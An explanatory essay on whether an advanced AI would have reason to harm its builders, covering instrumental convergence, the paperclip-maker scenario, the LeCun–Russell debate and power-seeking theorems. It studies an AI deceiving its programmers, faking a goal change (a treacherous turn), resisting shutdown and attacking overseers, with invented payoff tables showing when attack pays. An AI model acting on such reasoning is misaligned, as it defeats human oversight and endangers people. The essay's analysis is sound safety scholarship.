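# Would an AI have reason to harm the people who built it?

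## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) might cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. One long-standing argument in the field concludes that an advanced AI could attack its builders, the people and the company that design and train it. Newcomers tend to find this odd because the builders mean the AI no harm, have probably given it a routine task such as managing a warehouse, and haven't programmed it to resent them.

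The argument has three steps, none of which assumes that the AI is hostile. First, an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to remove whatever stands in its way. Second, its builders are the first obstacle, because they can switch it off or retrain it. Third, it would therefore remove them by force. People often treat these steps as one, but each answers a different question. The first is about whether the AI has a motive to act against anyone, the second is about whether that motive applies to its builders, and the third is about whether violence is the best means.

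Answering yes to one of these questions leaves the others open. An employee who hears that her job is at risk has a motive to keep it, and the manager who will decide is the obstacle. But she doesn't attack the manager. She works late, hides a mistake or applies elsewhere, partly because these things work better and partly because the thought of violence would horrify her. If the threat comes from a recession instead, the manager isn't the obstacle. Likewise, an AI could have a strong reason to stay in operation, but a government could be a greater threat to it than its builders are. So could the operators who run it day to day, who may not be the people who built it.

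### Final goals and instrumental goals

The argument is about artificial agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes these, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever way they believe will best achieve their goals. A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings. A chess program, for example, has the goal of winning because it picks the moves that lead to wins.

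A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake; an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. A woman driving to her sister's wedding wants to be at the wedding. She also wants petrol, but only because the car won't get there without it, and if the car ran on air she would drive past every filling station. Drivers on the same road have all sorts of destinations, and an onlooker can't guess them, yet the onlooker can safely bet that nearly all of them will stop for fuel sooner or later. The comparison comes from If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligence to be lethal if anyone builds it with current methods. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks that matter for getting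 its way.)

### Cleverness brings neither hatred nor kindness

Most later versions of the argument rest on two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have enormous skill of this kind and use it only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

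He acknowledges that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, and doesn't address how hard it would be in practice to give a machine the intended goal.

Bostrom's thesis could hold even if there are moral truths and anybody who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them. A machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to see that killing is wrong or that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he isn't stupid, and he could plan his week with great skill. *The Evolutionary Origin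 of Values* (2026) presents one objection to the thesis, that decision theory merely assumes the split between intelligence and values, whereas evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive.

Orthogonality gives no reason to expect a clever machine to hate people. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and never asked why an alien would. Expecting an AI to resent its servitude or crave domination is much the same mistake, since these are the passions of a social animal and a machine need not have any of them.

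Bostrom also warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have the traits people associate with great minds, such as curiosity, benevolence and some indifference to possessions. He thinks its builders might manage to instil these traits, but that it is probably easier to make a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), an opponent of Yudkowsky who replied to him point by point, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

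An AI could acquire a goal that its builders never chose, partly because builders often reward behaviour during training instead of writing a goal down, and the behaviour they reward can differ from what they care about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes some small cases. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. An AI is misaligned if it has goals that its builders did not intend and would not want. People disagree about whether failures like these would become catastrophic in a far more capable system, and Thorstad doubts that they would.

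### Goals that most agents would share

Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, offers a way to predict some of what a superintelligence would do, even if its final goals could be almost anything. He argues that some instrumental goals, like the petrol in the earlier example, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

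The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the case earlier, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present in a system unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He described these, in order:

- a drive for the system to model its own workings and improve itself;
- a drive to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which is a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is;
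- a drive to behave like the rational agent of economics;
- a drive to protect the utility function from change, and the system's measurements of its own success from corruption;
- a drive to protect itself from harm;
- a drive to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture given in Memphis in March 2008, explains the reasoning behind the list with the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot finds a way to learn faster, it will play better in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. But a careless change could accidentally alter its goal, and the damage would last just as long, so it also has a reason to study itself first and get clear about what its goal is. It should remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will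 waste money travelling in circles. It should also protect its goal, since a robot that no longer cared about chess would win few games. If somebody turns it off, it can't play chess, so it will try to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because they help with nearly everything.

Omohundro's robot resists shutdown, breaks into other computers to copy itself and steals resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He meant this as a warning to designers, who he thought could build something better if they took care. He found the part about shutdown so simple that he later wrote a post called *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016). In it he reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the idea to friends.

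Bostrom's list has five entries: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble, not because they feel a drive to do it. He also qualifies the list. Self-preservation matters only to an agent whose goal extends into the future. Software can copy itself, so the survival of one machine may matter less to it than the survival of its goal, and retraining could threaten it as much as being switched off. An agent might even change its own goals deliberately, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with good advisers may have little use for more intelligence, and one that arrives late among equally strong competitors may find no resources worth the effort of taking.

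Later writers often group all this under "power", meaning the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Tarsney points out that staying in operation, holding resources and knowing more all add to an agent's power. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals give an agent reason to seek power.

### Malice and indifference

The argument so far does not require an AI to wish anybody ill. In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that the danger is competence and not malice, in answers to the public that the Future of Life Institute published as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill if there is one in the valley. *But why would the AI kill us* repeats Yudkowsky's version, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms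 which it can use for something else". In If Anyone Builds It's *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, he and Soares compare such an AI to a chess program, which can crush a human player without feeling competitive. They hold that an AI could likewise act to preserve itself without the survival instinct that evolution gave people.

The ants are in the wrong place and die as a by-product, while in Yudkowsky's line people are raw material. Neither case singles anybody out, since the builders' atoms are no more useful than anyone else's. But if the AI harms people because they might interfere with it, it matters who they are and what they can do. Bostrom has both kinds of case in mind when he remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources. The AI has a particular reason to harm its builders only if it harms people as threats, so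 the second of the three questions depends on which kind of indifference one has in mind.

Indifference can also look like friendliness for a long time. A machine whose final goal is to calculate pi would work peacefully with people if that produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The change in its circumstances would be enough to cause this, even with the same final goal.

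### Deceiving, coercing, disempowering, killing

"Harm" here could mean that an AI deceives its builders about what it is doing or coerces them with threats. It could also mean that the AI helps bring about disempowerment, in which people permanently lose the ability to steer events, or that it kills its builders or everyone.

Thorstad separates three claims about power, each stronger than the last. The first is that power would be useful to agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents would pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A reason to accept one claim is not in itself a reason to accept the next, which Thorstad illustrates with money. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he does pursue it, at least to the extent of hoping for his salary each month. But he would not rob a bank, even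 if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek control over all of humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing.

Deception requires the least of an AI, which may only need to keep quiet about its aims. Killing on a large scale requires far more, so researchers look for the relevant abilities and tendencies one by one. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies for what they revealed about eight such properties. They rated both strategic deception and self-preservation "weakly plausible". They rated autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself without human help, "speculative"; the two available studies had conflicting results. These grades describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities.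 They also cover only models available up to mid-2025, and current models are much more capable.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. Instrumental convergence concerns the first kind, which one agent can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves other people healthier and more capable. So an AI that gains power disempowers people only if something else also happens, such as the AI taking resources they need or controlling them so that they can't interfere.

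Bales separates three forms the loss could take. In domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, perhaps because they can't get food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. The scope of an AI's goal heavily affects how much of this it would have reason to bring about. A system that has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute gains almost nothing from running the world, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, might have reason to suppress even slight human interference.

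Disenfranchisement need not hurt anyone physically. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real say and every realistic means of getting it back. This can happen without an AI seizing anything. Uuk and colleagues explain that people can lose control passively, by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer follow what the machines are doing. The argument about builders concerns active loss of control, in which an AI works against human oversight. The extreme case is a takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power without anyone having granted or traded it to them.

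Even a takeover leaves the third question open, because an AI that wants people's labour, or wants them out of its way, can use methods other than force. Bales compares it to a nation dealing with its neighbour. War uses up resources and the attacker may lose, while trade can bring in what the neighbour produces and give the neighbour a reason to keep the peace. People under attack would probably try to shut the AI down, using any other AIs they still controlled. A weak AI could not dominate anyone, and a strong enough one might have little to fear from people and little use for their work. Bales thinks the case for expecting disempowerment is most straightforward if there is a range of ability between the two and force serves the AI better than trade within that range.

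## A paperclip-making machine whose programmers consider switching it off

The usual example of an AI with a harmless-sounding goal is a machine that makes paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes one whose programmers come to fear it. The programmers build an experimental AI that is less intelligent than a person, give it materials and simple tools, and tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. It cares about nothing else, but it is clever enough to see that a more intelligent machine would make more paperclips. So it makes itself more intelligent, which the programmers never expected it to want or be able to do.

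By the time the programmers find out, the AI has roughly human intelligence, and they worry it might eventually turn them into paperclips. They don't switch it off straight away, because owning the first human-level AI would make them rich and famous. Instead they ask it what would calm their fears. The AI wants to stay on only because it can't make paperclips once it is off.

### What the machine tries

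The machine first considers promising to look after the programmers' welfare. It drops the idea because it would have no reason to keep its word once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers can probably work that out. Miller and colleagues use a simple game to explain the problem. Alice can be nice or mean to the AI, and the AI promises her a reward for being nice. Once she has been nice, the AI would lose something and gain nothing by giving her the reward, so it won't. Alice expects this, so she is mean. A reputation for honesty can sometimes solve the problem, but it helps less with a machine that could break its word, rewrite itself and then truthfully announce that it had become honest.

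The AI could also pretend to have changed. If this worked, it would be the best option for making paperclips, because the machine would keep its goal, fool everyone while it grew more intelligent, and turn on people once they could no longer stop it. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. But the AI is only about as clever as the people watching it, and it calculates that they are too likely to catch it.

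The machine therefore actually changes its goals, the possibility that most interests Miller and colleagues. It gives equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. It will now make fewer paperclips if it survives, but it is much more likely to survive, so it expects to make more overall. Later it realises that everyone outside the laboratory also has reason to fear it, so it changes its goals again, giving equal weight to paperclips, what its programmers want and the flourishing of humanity.

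The programmers then read about treacherous turns and get nervous again. The AI responds by rewriting its code so that people can understand its goals more easily. It then worries about blackmail, since anyone who credibly threatened to kill many people or destroy many paperclips could force it to change its goals for the worse. It gives itself a very strong aversion to giving in to blackmail and makes sure potential blackmailers know about it.

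Eventually the machine becomes far more intelligent than people and could do as it liked with them. If it still had its original goal, it would now turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It worries that its earlier self secretly planted a program to bring the old goal back, and it uses a lot of computing power to look for one. It briefly considers destroying itself as a precaution, then decides that the risk is too small to justify it.

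The human-level machine in this story never considers attacking its programmers. It has a strong reason to avoid being switched off, and the programmers are plainly the obstacle, but it only tries to reassure or fool them. It might have killed people much later, when nobody could switch it off, but it would then have killed the programmers along with everyone else, because their atoms are useful.

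The machine changes its goal, although Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an AI to protect its goals. Miller and colleagues use an example to explain why it might not just keep the old goal and act as though it had the new one. A villain holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that reads what you value, so good behaviour alone won't satisfy him. Miller and colleagues think a change of goals will usually make sense only if the AI expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others will treat it, and the others can at least partly see what its goal is. They conclude that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in some environment, but not in every environment.

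The story is therefore less comforting than it looks. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent wouldn't need to care how people treated it, so it would probably keep its original goal. And because the AI would gain more by successfully faking a change of goal than by really changing, the programmers would need evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues write that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

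### Comparing the options with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the AI's choice depends on. Suppose the AI values finishing its goal at 100 and being switched off at 0. The expected value of an option is the chance that it works multiplied by what the AI gets if it does.

If the AI submits, the programmers decide whether to switch it off, and they might leave it on because they want the fame. Misleading them preserves the AI's whole goal if it works. In a bargain, the AI agrees to make fewer paperclips and do other work for the programmers, and something such as a law that binds both sides enforces the agreement. Changing its own goals reassures the programmers most but gives up more paperclips. The AI judges these options by its original goal, because that is the goal it has when it chooses.

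| What the AI does | Programmers undecided, AI about as able as they are | Programmers about to flip the switch | Programmers undecided, AI far more able than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits | 30% × 100 = 30 | 0% × 100 = 0 | 30% × 100 = 30 |
| Misleads them | 40% × 100 = 40 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 90% × 100 = 90 |
| Bargains | 60% × 70 = 42 | 2% × 70 = 1.4 | 60% × 70 = 42 |
| Changes its own goals | 90% × 60 = 54 | 5% × 60 = 3 | 90% × 60 = 54 |
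| Attacks | 5% × 100 = 5 | 5% × 100 = 5 | 95% × 100 = 95 |

While the programmers are undecided and the AI is no smarter than they are, attacking is its worst option. When they are about to switch it off, attacking is its best option, even though it fails 19 times out of 20, because the alternatives are nearly hopeless. Attacking is also narrowly the best option for an AI that is far more capable than people.

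Both results are fragile. The desperate attack looks good because the AI loses nothing if it fails, since it was about to be switched off anyway. Suppose that after a failed attack people would also melt down the paperclips it had already made, a loss of 20. The attack is then worth 5 − 19 = −14, and the AI does better to change its goals and hope. The very able AI, which can beat people by force 95 times in 100, can probably fool them about as often. If its chance of misleading them rises from 90% to 97%, it has no reason to attack unless it loses something by keeping up the pretence.

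The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, analyzes the choice similarly. He compares an AI's best "rogue" option, its best way of seeking power that people did not intend it to have, with its best option that isn't rogue. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how happy she is in her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid prison.

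Two of those considerations are missing from the table. Let *p* be the chance that an attack works, *F* the extra loss if it fails, *H* how much the AI minds doing violence, and *B* the value of its best peaceful option. Attacking is better when

100*p* − *F*(1 − *p*) − *H* > *B*.

If *B* is 54, as it is for the AI that changes its goals, and *F* and *H* are both zero, the AI attacks once its chance of winning passes 54%. A penalty of 20 for failing raises that threshold to about 62%. If the AI also counts violence as a loss of 30 points, it needs about an 87% chance. If it counts violence as a loss of more than 46 points, it won't attack even when it is certain to win.

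Carlsmith thinks much of the older literature makes attack look inevitable because it imagines an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to worry about failure, and if it dislikes one way of taking over, it can probably find another that it doesn't mind. Even a slight preference for having taken over is then enough to make it try. He finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligence could end up in this position, especially if AI improves very fast, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent it.

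People disagree about *B* too. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one reader guessed that the best harmless alternative would be worth "very close to zero" to such an AI, because its values would barely overlap with ours. If *B* is only 1 and failure carries no extra penalty, an attack with a 2% chance of success is worth trying. So whether the AI has reason to attack depends a good deal on whether the programmers can offer it anything it wants.

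An AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a reason to harm anyone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's power to interrupt an AI is a disadvantage for almost any goal, whether or not the AI dislikes people. But it concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction", because we know the incentive's direction but not its size. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that staying on may be pointless if the task is done or another system can take over. Even an AI that prefers to stay on can't resist unless it can do something that would affect the switch.

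*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies another gap in the argument. The usual conclusion is that agents with many different goals, in many different situations, are likely to avoid shutdown. Predicting a catastrophe also requires showing that they would avoid it in situations where doing so would be catastrophic. An AI bent on disempowering humanity would resist being switched off, but Thorstad notes that this example assumes what the argument was supposed to establish, which is that an AI would be bent on disempowering humanity.

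### Does the wish to survive come from evolution?

Some critics reject the argument at an earlier stage. They doubt that the machine would mind being switched off in the first place.

In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors, who were often violent primates, had both. Intelligence helped them survive, as horns and claws help other animals, but it doesn't create a wish to dominate "any more than horns do". Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. LeCun and Zador suggested that if we had evolved from elephants, we might not link intelligence with dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over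 mates. LeCun and Zador suspected that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, had made a similar case. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, and stories about robot uprisings project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why so few people imagine an AI that develops along female lines, able to solve problems without wanting to annihilate innocents. He also expected engineers to build in safeguards, as they do for table saws and food processors, and thought they would have plenty of time because AI was progressing slowly. AI has since progressed much faster than he expected, which weakens his point about safeguards but not the one about motives.

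The philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* begins with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL, a spaceship's computer, learns that the crew plan to disconnect it and starts killing them. When the last astronaut pulls out its memory modules, it tells him that it is afraid. Boudry thinks viewers readily accept this because, until recently, natural selection had produced every goal-directed thing they knew. Selection favors survival and reproduction, so nearly all animals guard their lives, with a few exceptions, such as the honeybee that dies when it stings.

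Boudry would expect the same of AIs if people let them compete and reproduce unsupervised. He cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a fenced-off factory where millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce. In an earlier essay, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry considered the view of Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, that the race between AI companies is already a form of natural selection. Boudry thinks it is more like domesticating animals, because designers choose which systems to copy and prefer obedient ones. But domesticated animals sometimes run wild, and he thinks governments should probably ban AIs that can copy themselves.

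These critics agree with Bostrom more than one might expect. Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom also thinks it a mistake to give a machine the passions of a social animal. The critics make a good case against an AI with an urge to rule or a dread of death, but the paperclip maker has neither. It considers destroying itself at one point, and it values its survival only because surviving helps it make paperclips.

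### A reason that needs no instinct

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the reply that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. Russell described a toy model of a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan always includes pressing the button. Russell pointed out that its only goal is to fetch the coffee, and that it has "no built-in survival instinct" and no hatred or desire for power.

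Suppose the coffee is worth 100 and the human would interrupt the robot one time in a thousand. Leaving the human alone is worth 99.9 and pressing the button is worth 100. Pressing is worth slightly more however small the risk of interruption is. In terms of the earlier inequality, Russell has set the chance of success to 1 and the other two costs to zero, so an attack is better than any peaceful option that is even slightly uncertain. His model shows that a machine can have a reason to remove a person without having an instinct to do so. How a real robot would weigh that reason depends on the costs he left out.

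Zador objected that killing people is risky for a robot unless it is all-powerful, because others will retaliate, perhaps with robots they have built to protect people. An all-powerful robot, he argued, has endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in his model, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. His second point is fair, because people could permanently lose control of a machine that never hurt any of them.

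The same argument was still going on in 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that people don't behave like this. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, she said, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them.

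Mitchell is right about people, but they have many other things to do and would mind hurting someone over a coffee. An AI might not have those reasons for restraint. Her example shows that intelligent agents can choose not to act on most instrumental reasons, but it doesn't show whether a machine with a single goal would do the same.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further in the same essay. He thinks an AI could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and could fail at any moment. Survival would then have to be its most basic concern. He says you probably couldn't send such a robot to Mars, because it would tell you that the trip was too risky and that you should go yourself. An AI may well need such a body to care about survival for its own sake, but Hinton's argument requires only that it protect itself in order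 to achieve some other goal.

Training, like evolution, might make a machine value its survival for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could happen in theory. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down. Steps towards shutting down are then useful, and an agent that confuses what is useful with what is rewarding may come to collect a small reward for each one. It could then have an incentive to stay on and keep taking steps towards the switch without ever reaching it.

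### The kind of agent that would have this reason

However, only a certain kind of agent can have an instrumental reason, and the critics' argument is stronger on this point. LeCun first answered Russell that the robot's motive ends with its task, so you can turn it off once it has brought the coffee.

Boudry makes the same point with chess programs. No chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, although it can't win if someone unplugs it. Its goal covers only one game, or perhaps one move. He thinks designers should always limit an AI's goals in this way, telling it to pursue them only while it is running and subject to further instructions. They could also set its reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

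When Human Progress published the essay in its newsletter, readers objected. One argued that any AI moving around in the real world would soon break if it didn't protect itself. Boudry answered with the example of a drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up. The reader replied that even this drone must stay intact until it gets there. Both have a point, because the drone has a reason to survive the flight but none to outlive its target, and hardly any to seek power over the people who launched it.

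Carlsmith lists what an AI would need before it had a serious reason to seek power. It must make plans and stick to them, understand how power could help, and consider seeking it. It must also care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to hack into extra computers and use them.

He sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that plan over an unlimited future, but customers will want AIs that can grow a company over five years or manage a retirement fund. An AI could also acquire a long-range goal by accident. For example, its builders might train it to be harmless and find that it has come to care about minimising harm in the distant future.

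The paperclip maker is an extreme case because its programmers asked for as many paperclips as possible and set no deadline, so it can always make more by staying on. Boudry conceded to his readers that an AI able to take over the world would need stable goals and long-term planning, and that one could reasonably say it cared about those goals. He denies only that such traits come automatically with intelligence. When a reader cited experiments in which language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, Boudry called this behavior role-play that changes with the wording of the instructions.

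LeCun said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build an AI with open-ended goals and no safeguards, and compared it to building a car without brakes. Russell answered that people give machines the wrong goals all the time. LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as proof that the company had noticed a problem and fixed it.

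I think the example helps LeCun less than he supposed.

Facebook's engineers could change their software's objective because the software had no reason to prevent this, but the paperclip-making machine would have a reason to stop its programmers from changing its objective.

LeCun hasn't changed his mind. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but expects that "we will still be their boss" and will tell them what to work on. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that builders can make such systems safe by construction, with guardrails in their objectives, much as careful engineering and regulation make aeroplanes safe.

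### Positions in between

Some people accept that the motive is possible but doubt that it would lead to disaster. Jason Crawford (2023), who writes the Roots of Progress blog, isn't reassured by the arguments that AI is "just software" or has no will of its own, because bridges have no will either and sometimes collapse. He also takes cheating by AIs seriously. In one experiment, an AI that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

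But most cheating by people who work for others is like a lawyer overcharging a client, and Crawford asks what would turn it into an attempt to take over the world. The only answer he can find is extreme pressure to optimise. Bostrom, for instance, imagined an AI that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep checking them for ever and acquire more and more resources to do so, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. The AI safety wiki Arbital describes a similar machine, which only has to keep a button pressed but uses up another star to raise its chances of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

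Crawford replies that no customer would pay for this. A real paperclip factory has to make a profit, and its owners wouldn't even want to flood the market. On the earlier scale, raising the chance of success from 99.99% to 99.999% is worth 0.009 points, so an AI that gave any real weight to costs would soon stop checking. Arbital answers that a moderate AI might build a more extreme one to help it, like the sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a servant to fetch water and floods the room. Crawford considers this speculation on top of speculation.

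He also looked at an experiment in which AIs played millions of games of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to climb over walls. Some people took this as a sign that AIs will seize resources, but Crawford points out that the hiders ignored the ramps until the seekers had learned to use them. He admits that a more intelligent player might have thought further ahead. In 2023 he concluded that neither theory nor experiment gave strong grounds for expecting dangerous power-seeking, but that builders should still avoid giving advanced AIs unlimited goals.

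In his 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, Caplan agreed that a paperclip maker would want to control resources and hide its real thoughts from its programmers, but he disagreed that AIs were likely to become far more capable very quickly. He said he would be grateful to see self-driving cars before his younger son could drive, ten years later. He thought AIs might turn out dangerously "un-nice", but only because many governments would make them that way on purpose. This scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

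Yudkowsky asked Caplan to be more specific. Did he think that a paperclip maker would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, that it would be harmless at human level and would never get much smarter, or that only a government would build one? Another reader, John, noticed that Caplan had already agreed that a paperclip maker would harm people without hating them, which suggests that someone could build a dangerous AI by accident. That seems right, and it leaves Caplan relying mostly on his view that AIs would not gain a large advantage quickly. In the calculation above, he accepts the 100 points but doubts that *p* will ever be high.

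During the 2019 debate, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that the participants might disagree partly about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can give machines the right goals, but Russell would not be, given what is at stake. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, thought that everyone had missed the real question. He wrote that they should have debated how likely it is, given the world as it is and what we believe about the goals an AI might have, that seeking power is the best way to achieve those goals, or that an AI would learn to seek power.

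## Theorems on whether most goals favour gaining power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many simple environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which usually includes staying switched on. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2021, and most later theorems on the subject build on it.

### A robot with four places to end up

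The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts one step at a time. The situations the agent can be in are called states, and its actions take it from one state to another. Each state has a reward, a number for how good it is according to the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward over time as any other. The agents in the theorems always follow optimal policies, so they never make mistakes.

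A hypothetical robot can either press a switch that turns it off for good or go through a door and choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. The robot is patient, so it ignores the short time it takes to reach a room and chooses the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, and ties are practically impossible because the distribution is continuous. There is therefore a 1/4 chance that being off is best and a 3/4 chance that staying on is best.

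With *n* rooms, the probability that staying on is best is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 50% for one room, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine. Being off is only one outcome and each room is another, so when there are many rooms, the outcome the robot prefers is probably one of them, even if it has no particular aversion to being switched off.

The result depends on how much the robot values future rewards. A robot that cared only about the next moment would compare being off with standing in the corridor. If the rewards for both came from the same distribution, the robot would press the switch half the time, however many rooms there were.

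Turner and colleagues define power as the average value an agent could reach from a state, taken over the goals it might have. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets whatever reward that state happens to have, which is 1/2 on average. A robot in a corridor with two rooms can take the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, and with three rooms it can take the best of three, which is 3/4. Going through the door therefore counts as seeking power. (This 3/4 is an average reward, and another distribution would change it. The 75% chance that staying on is best is the same for every continuous distribution.)

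The exact definition also has to handle two nuisances. The agent can't change the reward of the state it is already in, and a total that runs on for ever can become infinite. Let γ be the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each moment counts compared with the one before it. Let *V*(*s*) be the most reward the agent could collect in total if it starts in state *s*, and let *R*(*s*) be the reward of *s* itself. Then

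Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

A robot that stays off and receives reward *r* at each step collects *r* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = *r*/(1 − γ). Subtracting *r* and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*, whose average is 1/2, as before.

### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues' theorems start with any goal and shuffle its rewards, so they don't require the rewards to be independent and random. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for being off and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the three rooms. It would press the switch. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four end states, and being off gets the 10 in only six of them. In the other 18, the robot goes through the door. In the theorems, "most" goals means most of the shuffled versions of each goal.

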